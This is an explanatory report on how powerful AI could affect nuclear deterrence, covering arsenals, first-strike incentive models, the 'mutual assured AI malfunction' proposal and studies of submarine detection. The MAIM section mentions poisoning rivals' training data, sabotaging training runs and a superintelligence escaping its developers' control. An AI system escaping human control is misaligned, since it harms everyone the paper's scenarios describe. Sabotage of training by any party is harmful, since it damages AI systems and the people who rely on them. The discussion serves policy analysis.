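# Nuclear deterrence and arms control when several states have powerful AI

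## What nuclear deterrence rests on, and three claims about AI

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and since the late 1950s that threat has limited conflict between the strongest of them. Artificial intelligence (AI) bears on deterrence in two ways. It may help one state find a rival's weapons, disrupt the networks that control them or shoot down the missiles that survive an attack. Armed forces are also bringing AI into the systems that inform decisions about nuclear war. The hardest case to judge is a world in which several states have powerful AI and none can use it to disarm the others. Nuclear arsenals, their readiness to fire and arms-control diplomacy may or may not remain as central in that world as they are now.

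### The second strike and the forces behind it

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear strike and answer with a devastating one. An arsenal that a rival can completely destroy in a surprise attack deters nobody. When both sides have second-strike capability, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition called mutual assured destruction. Geist and Lohn (2018), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, observe in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that both Cold War superpowers put up with this condition but hoped to escape it, the Americans through missile defence and the Soviets through civil defence.

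Nuclear deterrence limits coercion but doesn't end it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Russia considers vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Threats on behalf of allies are harder to make believable than threats in self-defence. Geist and Lohn cite an estimate by Denis Healey, a British defence minister, that 5 per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent.

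States protect their second strike by spreading warheads over forces that are hard to destroy for different reasons. The United States has silo missiles, submarines and bombers, together called the triad. Silos are hardened underground shafts in known places, and an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy each one. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count 400 US silo missiles with one warhead each. The United States also has 14 ballistic-missile submarines, which survive by staying hidden. Each has room for 20 missiles carrying an average of four or five warheads, so a single submarine that escaped an attack could still deliver 80 to 100 warheads. Bombers are easy targets on the ground, but crews can disperse them or take off on warning, and can turn back after takeoff. Ukrainian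 drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025. In the same year, Russia dispersed significant numbers of its strategic bombers to three more airbases.

Russia and China also field mobile launchers, heavy vehicles that carry and fire nuclear missiles and survive by moving and hiding. The United States has none. Winter-Levy says this is because the public would not have accepted nuclear missiles on the highway. Britain relies only on submarines.

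Forces also differ in alert posture, which is how ready they are to fire and how quickly. Modern warheads are accurate enough to destroy silos, so a state that waits out an attack may lose its silo missiles. Under launch on warning, a state avoids this by firing after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. This posture depends on early warning, which consists of the satellites and radars that report missile launches and the staff who judge the reports. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, help leaders decide whether to fire, and transmit their orders.

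China is building a launch-on-warning system. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars then probably confirm the track independently, early enough for leaders to order a counterstrike before the first detonation. China still affirms its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Launch on warning saves missiles that an attack might destroy, but it gives leaders only minutes to judge whether the warning is real.

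That trade-off is a problem of strategic stability, in which no side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. Geist and Lohn point out that the requirements of strategic stability conflict. Large, automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack, but it makes disaster likely in a crisis, when leaders move nuclear forces to send signals and may misread one another.

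Governments have two broad ways of managing these dangers together. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, with verification, which uses inspections, sensors or data exchange to check whether states comply. New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Nuclear risk reduction means measures such as hotlines and launch notices, which make nuclear war less likely without necessarily limiting weapons. In September 2024, for example, China notified the United States, France and others before it test-launched an intercontinental missile, though it did not notify Japan or the Philippines (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the treaty model of two superpowers can work for three nuclear "peers" and sees more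 promise in looser cooperation.

### The arsenals in 2026

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025), and most of the decline since then happened in the 1990s. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there were 12,187 in January 2026. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Military stockpiles, the warheads available for use, grew by about 130 in a year. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

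| State | Deployed, 2026 | Stockpile, 2025 | Stockpile, 2026 | Total with retired warheads, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
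| North Korea | 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| **World** | **4,012** | **9,614** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

All of these are January estimates, and some are uncertain. The Russian increase comes mostly from a reassessment of old stock. The Federation of American Scientists publishes nearly identical figures, but they are not an independent check because Kristensen and Korda compile both sets.

China's arsenal is the fastest growing. The US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that this would still be only about a quarter of the present Russian or US stockpile. To reach that number, China would have to add some 75 to 95 warheads a year, and it added an estimated 20 in 2025. Kristensen and colleagues think the projection is feasible but uncertain. They can reproduce the present US estimate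 of over 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to China's new silos. They also note that US intelligence projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's count for 2020 was still in the low 200s.

China's motive is also disputed. Many in Washington think it is racing to reach parity with the United States. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, instead concludes from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size and shape of the force have followed the leaders' judgement of who the main adversary is.

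### How a state could lose its second strike

A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy or block so much of a rival's nuclear force that the attacker could tolerate the retaliation. It consists mostly of counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. Lalwani names three ways to prevent retaliation. The attacker could find and destroy the weapons, which means locating every submarine and mobile launcher as well as hitting every silo. It could disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so that the surviving weapons never receive an order. Or it could intercept the surviving missiles in flight. An attacker may combine these methods, and the better its defences, the fewer weapons it has to destroy before launch.

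AI could be non-decisive, meaning that it gives a state large economic and military advantages but not the power to disarm or subdue a nuclear-armed rival. Winter-Levy argues that, as long as deterrence holds, even a state far ahead in AI would have to restrain itself for fear of nuclear retaliation. He and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold, although a sudden leap in AI could change their minds.

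Perry World House, writing in late 2026, treats China as a global leader in AI alongside the United States, which leaves the other seven nuclear-armed states some way behind. But a ranking of these countries' AI models is a poor guide to how far apart they are militarily. Armed forces gain from a technology when they work it into training, doctrine and routine, and Perry World House judges this to be slow enough that military uses of AI will stay in flux for years. A country with second-best models could be closer to the leader than expected from its models if its military is well organised, or further behind if it is not.

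### The worry in 2018

Geist and Lohn's report is an early statement of the fear that AI could upset nuclear deterrence. It drew on three workshops RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from nuclear security, AI research, government and industry, and it looked ahead to 2040. Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability, but they disagreed about how. In San Francisco, a group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in training neural networks to produce convincing fakes, disagreed. It thought most machine learning techniques are inherently open to deception, so states could keep their launchers hidden.

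The point in the report that has held up best is that a tracking system need only look capable to be destabilising, because the rival cannot rule out an attack. A system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. RAND's short public summary, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), also gave reasons for hope, since better analysis of an adversary's actions could prevent misreadings and AI might in time make fewer errors than people.

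The report's three workshops took place in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. They record what invited experts feared at the time, but not how likely it was. In one scenario, New START collapsed and Russia gained a significant lead in long-range weapons by the early 2030s. In another, China reached parity. The treaty is no longer in force and China's arsenal has grown, but Russia has not gained that lead and China has not reached parity.

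### Obsolete, more dangerous, or little changed

Three competing claims about AI are that it will make nuclear deterrence obsolete, that it will make deterrence more dangerous without ending it, and that it will change little.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a guarded case for obsolescence, arguing that a large AI lead *could* let one state disarm its rivals. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender has the advantage. Pimpale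 thinks AI-assisted research and development could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

That prediction is testable and demanding. Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made both free, total costs would fall two- to threefold. For a tenfold cut, the cost of production, including technicians and materials, would also have to fall three- to fivefold. Pimpale's partial answer is that components carry large engineering costs of their own. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand.

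He also predicts that rivals who see such a lead coming will enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning, well before anyone has built the new systems. These changes will be easier to observe but harder to interpret, because China is already enlarging its arsenal and appears to be moving towards launch on warning. Zhang attributes the build-up to a new main adversary, an explanation that does not depend on AI.

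In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball argues that AI makes nuclear deterrence more dangerous. He says AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement, and commanders under pressure may choose from options drawn up by an algorithm. They will also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. He therefore considers human control, the commitment that people rather than machines decide on the use of nuclear weapons, necessary but insufficient. Experiments can test whether people under stress defer to a machine that is wrong.

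Kimball also thinks weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation, citing India's attack on Pakistan in 2025. That attack supports only the first half of his prediction. India struck air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to SIPRI, but both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

At the RAND workshops, the participants who expected little to change tended to think more about technology than about strategy or policy. Geist and Lohn called them "Complacents" and suspected that the workshops underrepresented them, since the participants cared more about AI safety than is usual in their fields. Complacents expected scarce data and good decoys to defeat even the AI of 2040. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, presents a newer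 argument that militaries test their systems strictly and want them to work, and that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis, so it is unclear why anyone would automate early warning completely. The article does not fully endorse this view, since it treats the danger as depending on how much a state trusts its second-strike capability, with the least confident states the most likely to gamble on AI.

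If "little changed" is right, the nuclear forces of the mid-2030s will look much like today's, and their submarines will still be hard to find. AI in NC3 will still be limited to supporting tasks, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance and running training simulators. Kristensen and Korda assume that most of it is used this way today, but they count the subject among the growing uncertainties, and every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret.

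## Theory: when an AI lead would make a first strike worth trying

Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, two leading theorists of nuclear deterrence, held that nuclear weapons change what decides a dispute between states. Without them, the side with the stronger economy and army usually prevails. When each side can destroy the other, the outcome depends more on resolve, which is how much each side cares about the issue and how much risk of nuclear war it will accept. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy described this as a shift from a balance of power to a balance of nerves. One of his examples is North Korea. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times larger than North Korea's, yet they have little ability to make it give way on anything it considers vital. This is limited evidence for the effect of nuclear weapons, because North Korea was already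 defying both countries before its first nuclear test in 2006.

The superpowers never acted as if only resolve mattered. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, points out that both kept acquiring weapons for fighting a nuclear war, beyond what they needed to threaten each other's cities. He draws on the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that the survivability of a state's arsenal depends on technology and can be lost. More accurate missiles make hardened silos easier to destroy, and better sensors make submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, especially if AI can sort through the data fast enough.

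These two views conflict less than they appear to. Resolve decides disputes between states that can both retaliate, but a state that had lost its second-strike capability would have little to back up its resolve. The two camps disagree about how sure an attacker would have to be that its rival had lost that capability.

### Why the leading state might still hold back

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think the attacker would have to be almost certain of success. Without that certainty, they argue, the rival's ability to retaliate limits what the state with the best AI can demand. It cannot safely demand territory or a change of regime, because a nuclear-armed government might risk war over either.

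To escape that cap, a president would have to risk the country's cities on an AI system being right. Lalwani imagines an adviser who says that an AI system knows with 100 per cent certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe this and launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons because of it. Nobody could test the claim beforehand. The political scientist James Fearon makes the same point in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by running it every day, but a disarming first strike happens once. With no real cases to check against, it would be very hard to tell whether an AI system's forecast of success was better than a human one or badly misleading.

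Winter-Levy adds that the United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm or subdue it. American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate such an attack, and they did not want to start another war. This is encouraging but weak evidence that a state with an AI lead would hold back. The American stockpile was small for most of that period, and a large Soviet army stood in central Europe, so restraint was also prudent.

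A fast and secret lead is the hardest test of the argument. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. If a state has to fill the oceans with sensors or build thousands of interceptors, rivals will see the work and have time to respond. But if it only gets much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, rivals may not notice. A sudden leap of this kind could change his and Lalwani's minds. Even then, he expects armed forces to adapt more slowly than the technology advances, because they would still have to test the system, rewrite doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps.

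Secrecy also limits how a government can use such a lead. It cannot use a hidden capability to extract concessions without revealing it, and the rival can then move its launchers, change its codes and build decoys. A secret lead is therefore much more useful for an attack than for blackmail, which makes it a narrower but worse danger than the usual picture of an AI superpower dictating terms.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks a quick race might be safer because it would shorten the period in which states misjudge one another's capabilities. Her argument requires the race to be open, since states would still misjudge a rival whose fast lead they could not see.

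### A threshold for striking first

How sure is sure enough? Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

- V is the prize, or what the attacker gains if the strike succeeds. V* is the value at which attacking and waiting are equally attractive.
- I is the cost of attacking, which the attacker pays whether or not the strike works.
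- π is the chance of success, meaning that the strike destroys or blocks the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate.
- D is the loss from retaliation if the strike fails.

The formula comes from comparing an attack with waiting. An attacker gains V with probability π, loses D with probability 1 − π, and loses I in either case, so attacking is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I on average. Tan treats waiting as survival under the status quo and gives it a value of zero. The threshold is the V at which the two choices are worth the same.

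If the cost of attacking is negligible (I = 0), only the chance of success and the loss from retaliation matter:

| Chance of success (π) | Smallest prize worth striking for (V*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | D |
| 0.9 | 0.11D |
| 0.99 | 0.01D |

At even odds of success, a first strike is worth trying only if the prize is worth at least as much as everything the attacker would lose to retaliation. At 99 per cent, a prize worth about a hundredth of that is enough. If retaliation would kill 10 million people, an attacker 99 per cent sure of success would be accepting 100,000 deaths on average, and states have accepted losses of that size in conventional wars. So a calculating leader wouldn't need certainty. Deterrence holds in this model because the loss from retaliation (D) is enormous and the chance of success (π) is hard to raise. Real leaders may be more cautious than the formula implies, which treats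 a 1 per cent chance of losing 10 million people as no worse than the certain loss of 100,000.

Raising π is hard because a disarming strike requires several tasks to all succeed. An attacker might have to find the submarines, find the mobile launchers, destroy the silos and delay the order to retaliate. If each of these four tasks has an independent 97 per cent chance of success, the whole attack has only an 89 per cent chance. To reach 99 per cent overall, each task would need about a 99.75 per cent chance. Whether AI could find submarines and launchers that reliably is a technical question.

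D is not fixed either. A partly successful strike leaves the rival with fewer weapons, so AI could make attacking more tempting by reducing the retaliation, even if a complete strike remained unlikely. Winter-Levy says nuclear policy specialists still debate how much this reduction matters. Most academics think relative numbers hardly matter, because a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would still devastate the United States. US policy has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so the ability to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible is worth having. Someone who holds this view will find a first strike thinkable at a much lower level of AI capability.

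The formula also leaves out the fear of being struck first, which may matter more than anything in it. Waiting has a value of zero only if the rival will wait too. Suppose a leader thinks the rival is about to attack with probability q, and that being attacked would also have a value of −D. Waiting is then worth −qD, and with I = 0 the threshold falls to (1 − π − q)D/π, which reaches zero when q = 1 − π. A leader who is 90 per cent sure of success and sees a 10 per cent chance of being attacked would do as well to strike as to wait, even if victory brought no gain. Being struck first would probably be worse than a failed first strike, because the rival's whole force would be intact, so an even smaller chance of attack would be enough. Loss reaches a similar conclusion. He doubts that AI can make a disarming strike reliable, but thinks it could provide a "good enough" capability to tempt a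 leader who believes an attack is imminent.

Leaders may also misjudge π. If the true chance of success is 90 per cent and an AI system reports 99 per cent, the attacker will strike for a prize one-eleventh as large as it should demand. Attackers have overestimated their success before. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 Iraqi mobile launchers, but the official survey of the air campaign could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that this error is most likely while a technology is new, when people tend to think it works better than it does. With experience, they may come to trust it too little instead. If so, the risk of a mistaken strike will be greatest when AI systems first appear able to find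 a rival's weapons.

### More than two nuclear rivals

Tan's formula has one attacker and one victim, but the United States faces both Russia and China. A successful strike on either would leave the other able to retaliate. The prize would be smaller because the surviving rival would still limit what the United States could demand. The United States would also have used up many of its weapons, and the survivor would have strong reason to put its forces on higher alert.

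Disarming both at once would be harder. If each attack had a 90 per cent chance of success and the two were independent, the chance of disarming both would be 81 per cent. If failure against either caused a loss of D, the threshold would more than double, from 0.11D to 0.23D. Third parties therefore make a first strike less attractive, at least to an attacker that considers what other states could do after it strikes the first.

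Additional rivals make arms racing worse, though, even if no state wants superiority. A state needs more weapons to deal with two rivals at once than with one, and neither rival can be sure it won't face the whole force alone. US planners might regard their 3,700 warheads as barely enough for Russia and China together, but Chinese planners, with 620, have to consider what all 3,700 could do to China. If China builds more in response, US planners will see a second large arsenal to cover, and India will see a larger one next door.

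AI may also add states without nuclear weapons to the list of potential attackers. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that South Korea already plans to attack North Korea's nuclear forces with conventional weapons if necessary. If South Korea acquired much better AI for tracking launchers, North Korea would have to worry about another potential attacker, which warhead counts would not include.

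### Why small vulnerabilities can cause large reactions

An attacker needs much more confidence to strike than a defender needs to react. A first strike with a 50 per cent chance of success would be reckless for almost any gain. But a government that learned it had a 50 per cent chance of losing its entire arsenal would treat this as an emergency, and would probably do the same at 10 per cent. This explains Geist and Lohn's warning that a tracking system is destabilising even if it only looks capable.

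Some steps a frightened state might take to protect its second strike would also raise the risk of an unintended nuclear war. Winter-Levy gives several examples on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Crews may drive mobile launchers faster to make them harder to track, which makes accidents more likely. Commanders may communicate less for fear of interception. Leaders who fear losing contact with their forces may let more junior officers order a launch. Fearon suggests that a state facing greatly improved missile defences might even smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. That would restore deterrence, but the devices would be very hard to monitor or negotiate away.

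Reassurance is difficult because the leading state cannot easily prove that it lacks a capability. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily determine what a secret AI system would infer from secret data. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can do.

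As the Modern War Institute article points out, uncertainty may make states less willing to strike first, even as it encourages them to build more weapons and spy more aggressively. An attacker that suspects it is looking at decoys should lower its estimate of π. This restraint is least dependable in a severe crisis, when a leader who expects to be attacked may strike despite poor odds.

### Attacking the AI programme instead

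A state that expects to lose its second strike could also attack its rival's AI programme before the rival can build anything with it. This would be a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects its position to get worse, even though no enemy attack is imminent. Pimpale lists disrupting the supply chain, poisoning training data and sabotaging training runs as possible measures, and says that bombing data centres or killing researchers would probably start a war. He thinks such measures work only early, because a rival with a large lead will already have trained the AI it needs. The lagging state would therefore have to act before anyone knew whether the lead would matter.

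*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this incentive into a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. It concerns superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. An AI Safety Newsletter issue of the same title, published by the organisation that Hendrycks directs, summarises the reasoning. A state that built superintelligence would either keep control of it, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals lose in both cases, so they would probably threaten to sabotage the project. If every state expected this, none would make an open bid for dominance. Rivals' options range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres.

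Tan's model suggests why a threat of this kind might be needed. If superintelligence escapes control, both states suffer the loss, whichever of them built it. A state deciding whether to build first faces that loss either way, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision. The threat of sabotage would affect it, because sabotage would harm only the state that raced ahead. Tan himself recommends making developers liable for unsafe AI and sharing the gains. His result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Winter-Levy doubts that technological dominance turns into political control so easily, and points to the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

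Critics have raised several practical problems with MAIM. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack that is hard to mistake. Under MAIM, a state would have to act earlier, based on a judgement about what is happening inside a rival's data centre. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior US officials still refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute article, there would probably be no equivalent signal when a state reaches superintelligence.

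Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry about what happens under MAIM when the milder measures stop working. Important AI projects will become better guarded, perhaps with AI finding and fixing their security flaws, until only missiles threaten them. A state could then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. MAIM also works only if all the governments involved already believe in it, since a state that doesn't expect sabotage won't be deterred by it. It might not last either, because developers will need fewer large data centres, the obvious targets, as algorithms and chips improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think MAIM deserves study, because even a temporary delay would give governments and researchers time to make AI safer. They could not determine whether MAIM or an unrestrained race carries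 the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

In reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. On this view, the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone approves of it, and the practical task is to make it more stable. This is a fair reply to people who object to the threat on principle, but it does less to address the problem of detection, because states that cannot tell when a rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage will be prone to attack too early or too late.

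Other writers prefer to reduce the incentive to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Resilience does not require a rival's agreement, but it could make a lagging state more anxious by making the leader's programme harder to stop through sabotage.

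Fearon disputes the premise, arguing that a state with weaker AI that can still destroy some of its rival's cities is dangerous to invade and can resist coercion on its most vital interests, so it has much less reason to attack data centres. The case for preventive attack is therefore strongest if AI will make nuclear deterrence obsolete, and weak if AI will not be decisive. But governments will have to choose before they know which is true. A lagging state that did bomb a data centre would also be relying on its own nuclear weapons to limit the response.

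## Technical studies of finding submarines and mobile missiles

To carry out a disarming first strike, an attacker would have to find nearly all of its rival's submarines and mobile launchers. Researchers outside government have used published physics, search theory and simulated satellites to estimate how close sensors and AI could come to doing this. Most expect submarines to stay hidden for decades. Mobile launchers are less safe, and their survival depends more on how their crews operate them.

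### Why sound is the main signal under water

Seawater absorbs radio and radar waves over short distances, so the sensors that find aircraft are nearly useless against a submerged submarine. Light reaches a little deeper. The *Non acoustic Sub Detection Primer*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the current limit of laser sensing at a depth of about 200 metres. Clouds also interfere with lasers on satellites. A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but this is detectable only within about a kilometre, according to Stefanick (2025) in *Undersea nuclear forces*. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the surface waves from a fast, shallow submarine, but a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and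 challenges to nuclear stability*.

Sound carries much further underwater than light or radio waves, and a nuclear submarine's propeller and machinery constantly make noise. Passive sonar detects this noise without revealing the listener, but it gives only the direction of the source and at best a rough distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. A submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the echo, so it usually has time to move away.

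Passive sonar has become less effective as submarines have become quieter. In 2009 a British and a French ballistic-missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other. Detection range also depends heavily on the submarine's speed and local conditions. Stefanick reproduces a Chinese naval estimate that a US array towed behind a ship could detect a Chinese submarine near the Miyako Strait, between Taiwan and Japan's main islands, at 1 to 6 km if it was moving slowly and at up to 49 km if it was moving fast. Background noise in the deep South China Sea varies a hundredfold between winter and summer.

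False alarms also limit sonar detection. Software may have to classify sounds as submarines or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. With a million classifications, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 false contacts an hour. Operators can make the software less sensitive, but then it will miss quiet submarines.

### What AI could add

The boldest predictions rest on combining sensors. Asia Times has reported a claim that by the 2030s AI will locate submarines using transmitters and receivers on ships, aircraft and drone boats. The engineer David Stupples compares this to how radar made the skies transparent. Some Chinese articles say such a network could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, respond that this would require many layers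 of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound.

The statistical idea behind these predictions is sound. Suppose three independent sensors each mistake noise for a submarine one time in a hundred. All three will make that mistake at once only one time in a million. But if each has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real submarine, all three will notice it only 51 per cent of the time. Software can do better by pooling the raw data before deciding whether anything is there, but the sensors then have to send far more data over links that an enemy can jam or cut. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, which differs from system to system, tracking software loses its targets even with unlimited computing power.

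Eli Sanchez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the proposed technologies one by one. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), he concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that the gain is incremental. He thinks a threat to ballistic-missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. He used rough, order-of-magnitude estimates, described in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, to determine whether each technology falls short by a little or by a factor of thousands. He found that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what limits detection now, and that satellite sensors and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future.

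Rough estimates can rule out a technology that is thousands of times too weak. They are less helpful for AI-aided sonar, where the size of the gain matters. For that, Sanchez relies on results demonstrated in the unclassified literature, which Stefanick reads similarly. Neural networks classify underwater sounds better than older software when they have enough training data, but they still get worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise.

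CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* is more optimistic, predicting that quantum sensing will alter undersea warfare as radar altered the air war over Europe. Some claim that quantum magnetometers could detect a submarine at 6 km. Because a magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, going from 1 km to 6 km requires about 200 times the sensitivity, and Stefanick expects decoys to fool such a sensitive instrument easily. Still, a reliable 6 km sensor on an aircraft could matter more than AI-aided sonar, because an aircraft covers water far faster than a submarine does.

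### How long a search takes

Stefanick uses a hypothetical search to show how much sonar would have to improve. Five ballistic-missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Russian or Chinese patrol waters. The United States sends ten attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines. It already knows which region of 600,000 square kilometres each target is in, so it puts two hunters in each region. A hunter moves at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 km on either side, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. Two hunters need 1,500 hours, or about 63 days, to sweep their region once.

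That would be enough to find a target that stayed still. A moving submarine can wander into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it after t days is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the time needed to sweep the region once. After 63 days, the chance is 63 per cent. The first row below is Stefanick's case, which he rounds to 180 days and 10 per cent. The other rows apply the same formula to better sonar.

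| Detection range | Days to reach a 95% chance for each submarine | Chance of finding all five in 60 days | Chance of finding all five in 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 187 | 9% | 0.001% |
| 20 km | 94 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 40 km | 47 | 90% | 0.6% |
| 100 km | 19 | over 99.9% | 14% |

An evolutionary gain could therefore matter in a long conventional war, since doubling the range would raise the chance of finding all five submarines within two months from 9 to 45 per cent. But it would do almost nothing for a surprise attack. Even a tenfold gain leaves only a 14 per cent chance of finding them all in a week, and the hunters would have to keep following each submarine until they found the last one. The example also favours the hunters by assuming that there are no false alarms or decoys and that nobody is hunting the attack submarines.

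The hunters could avoid the search by waiting outside a rival's port and following each submarine as it leaves. The US Navy did this during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the United States could count the Soviet ballistic-missile submarines and had an attack submarine following each one at sea. But American submarines were then much quieter than Soviet ones, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. A hunter that knows only its target's direction will eventually lose contact unless it can move faster than the target without being heard.

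### American, Russian and Chinese waters

American ballistic-missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Searching an area ten times larger takes about ten times as long, so Stefanick expects the submarines to remain essentially invulnerable at sea for at least 20 years.

Underwater drones would not soon make submarines easy to track. They lack the endurance to follow a submarine for a whole patrol, so they would have to work in relays. If a drone could signal to the next one 10 km away, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. A signal that carried 10 km would probably also alert the submarine.

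Russian and Chinese submarines have to pass near US allies to reach the open ocean, and they tend to stay in defended home waters called bastions. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. China is thought to use the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and parts of the East China Sea. A bastion is easier to search than the open ocean because it is smaller, but the defender can fill it with seabed sensors, mines and patrol aircraft. The defender can also use active sonar freely, because it doesn't need to conceal its sensors.

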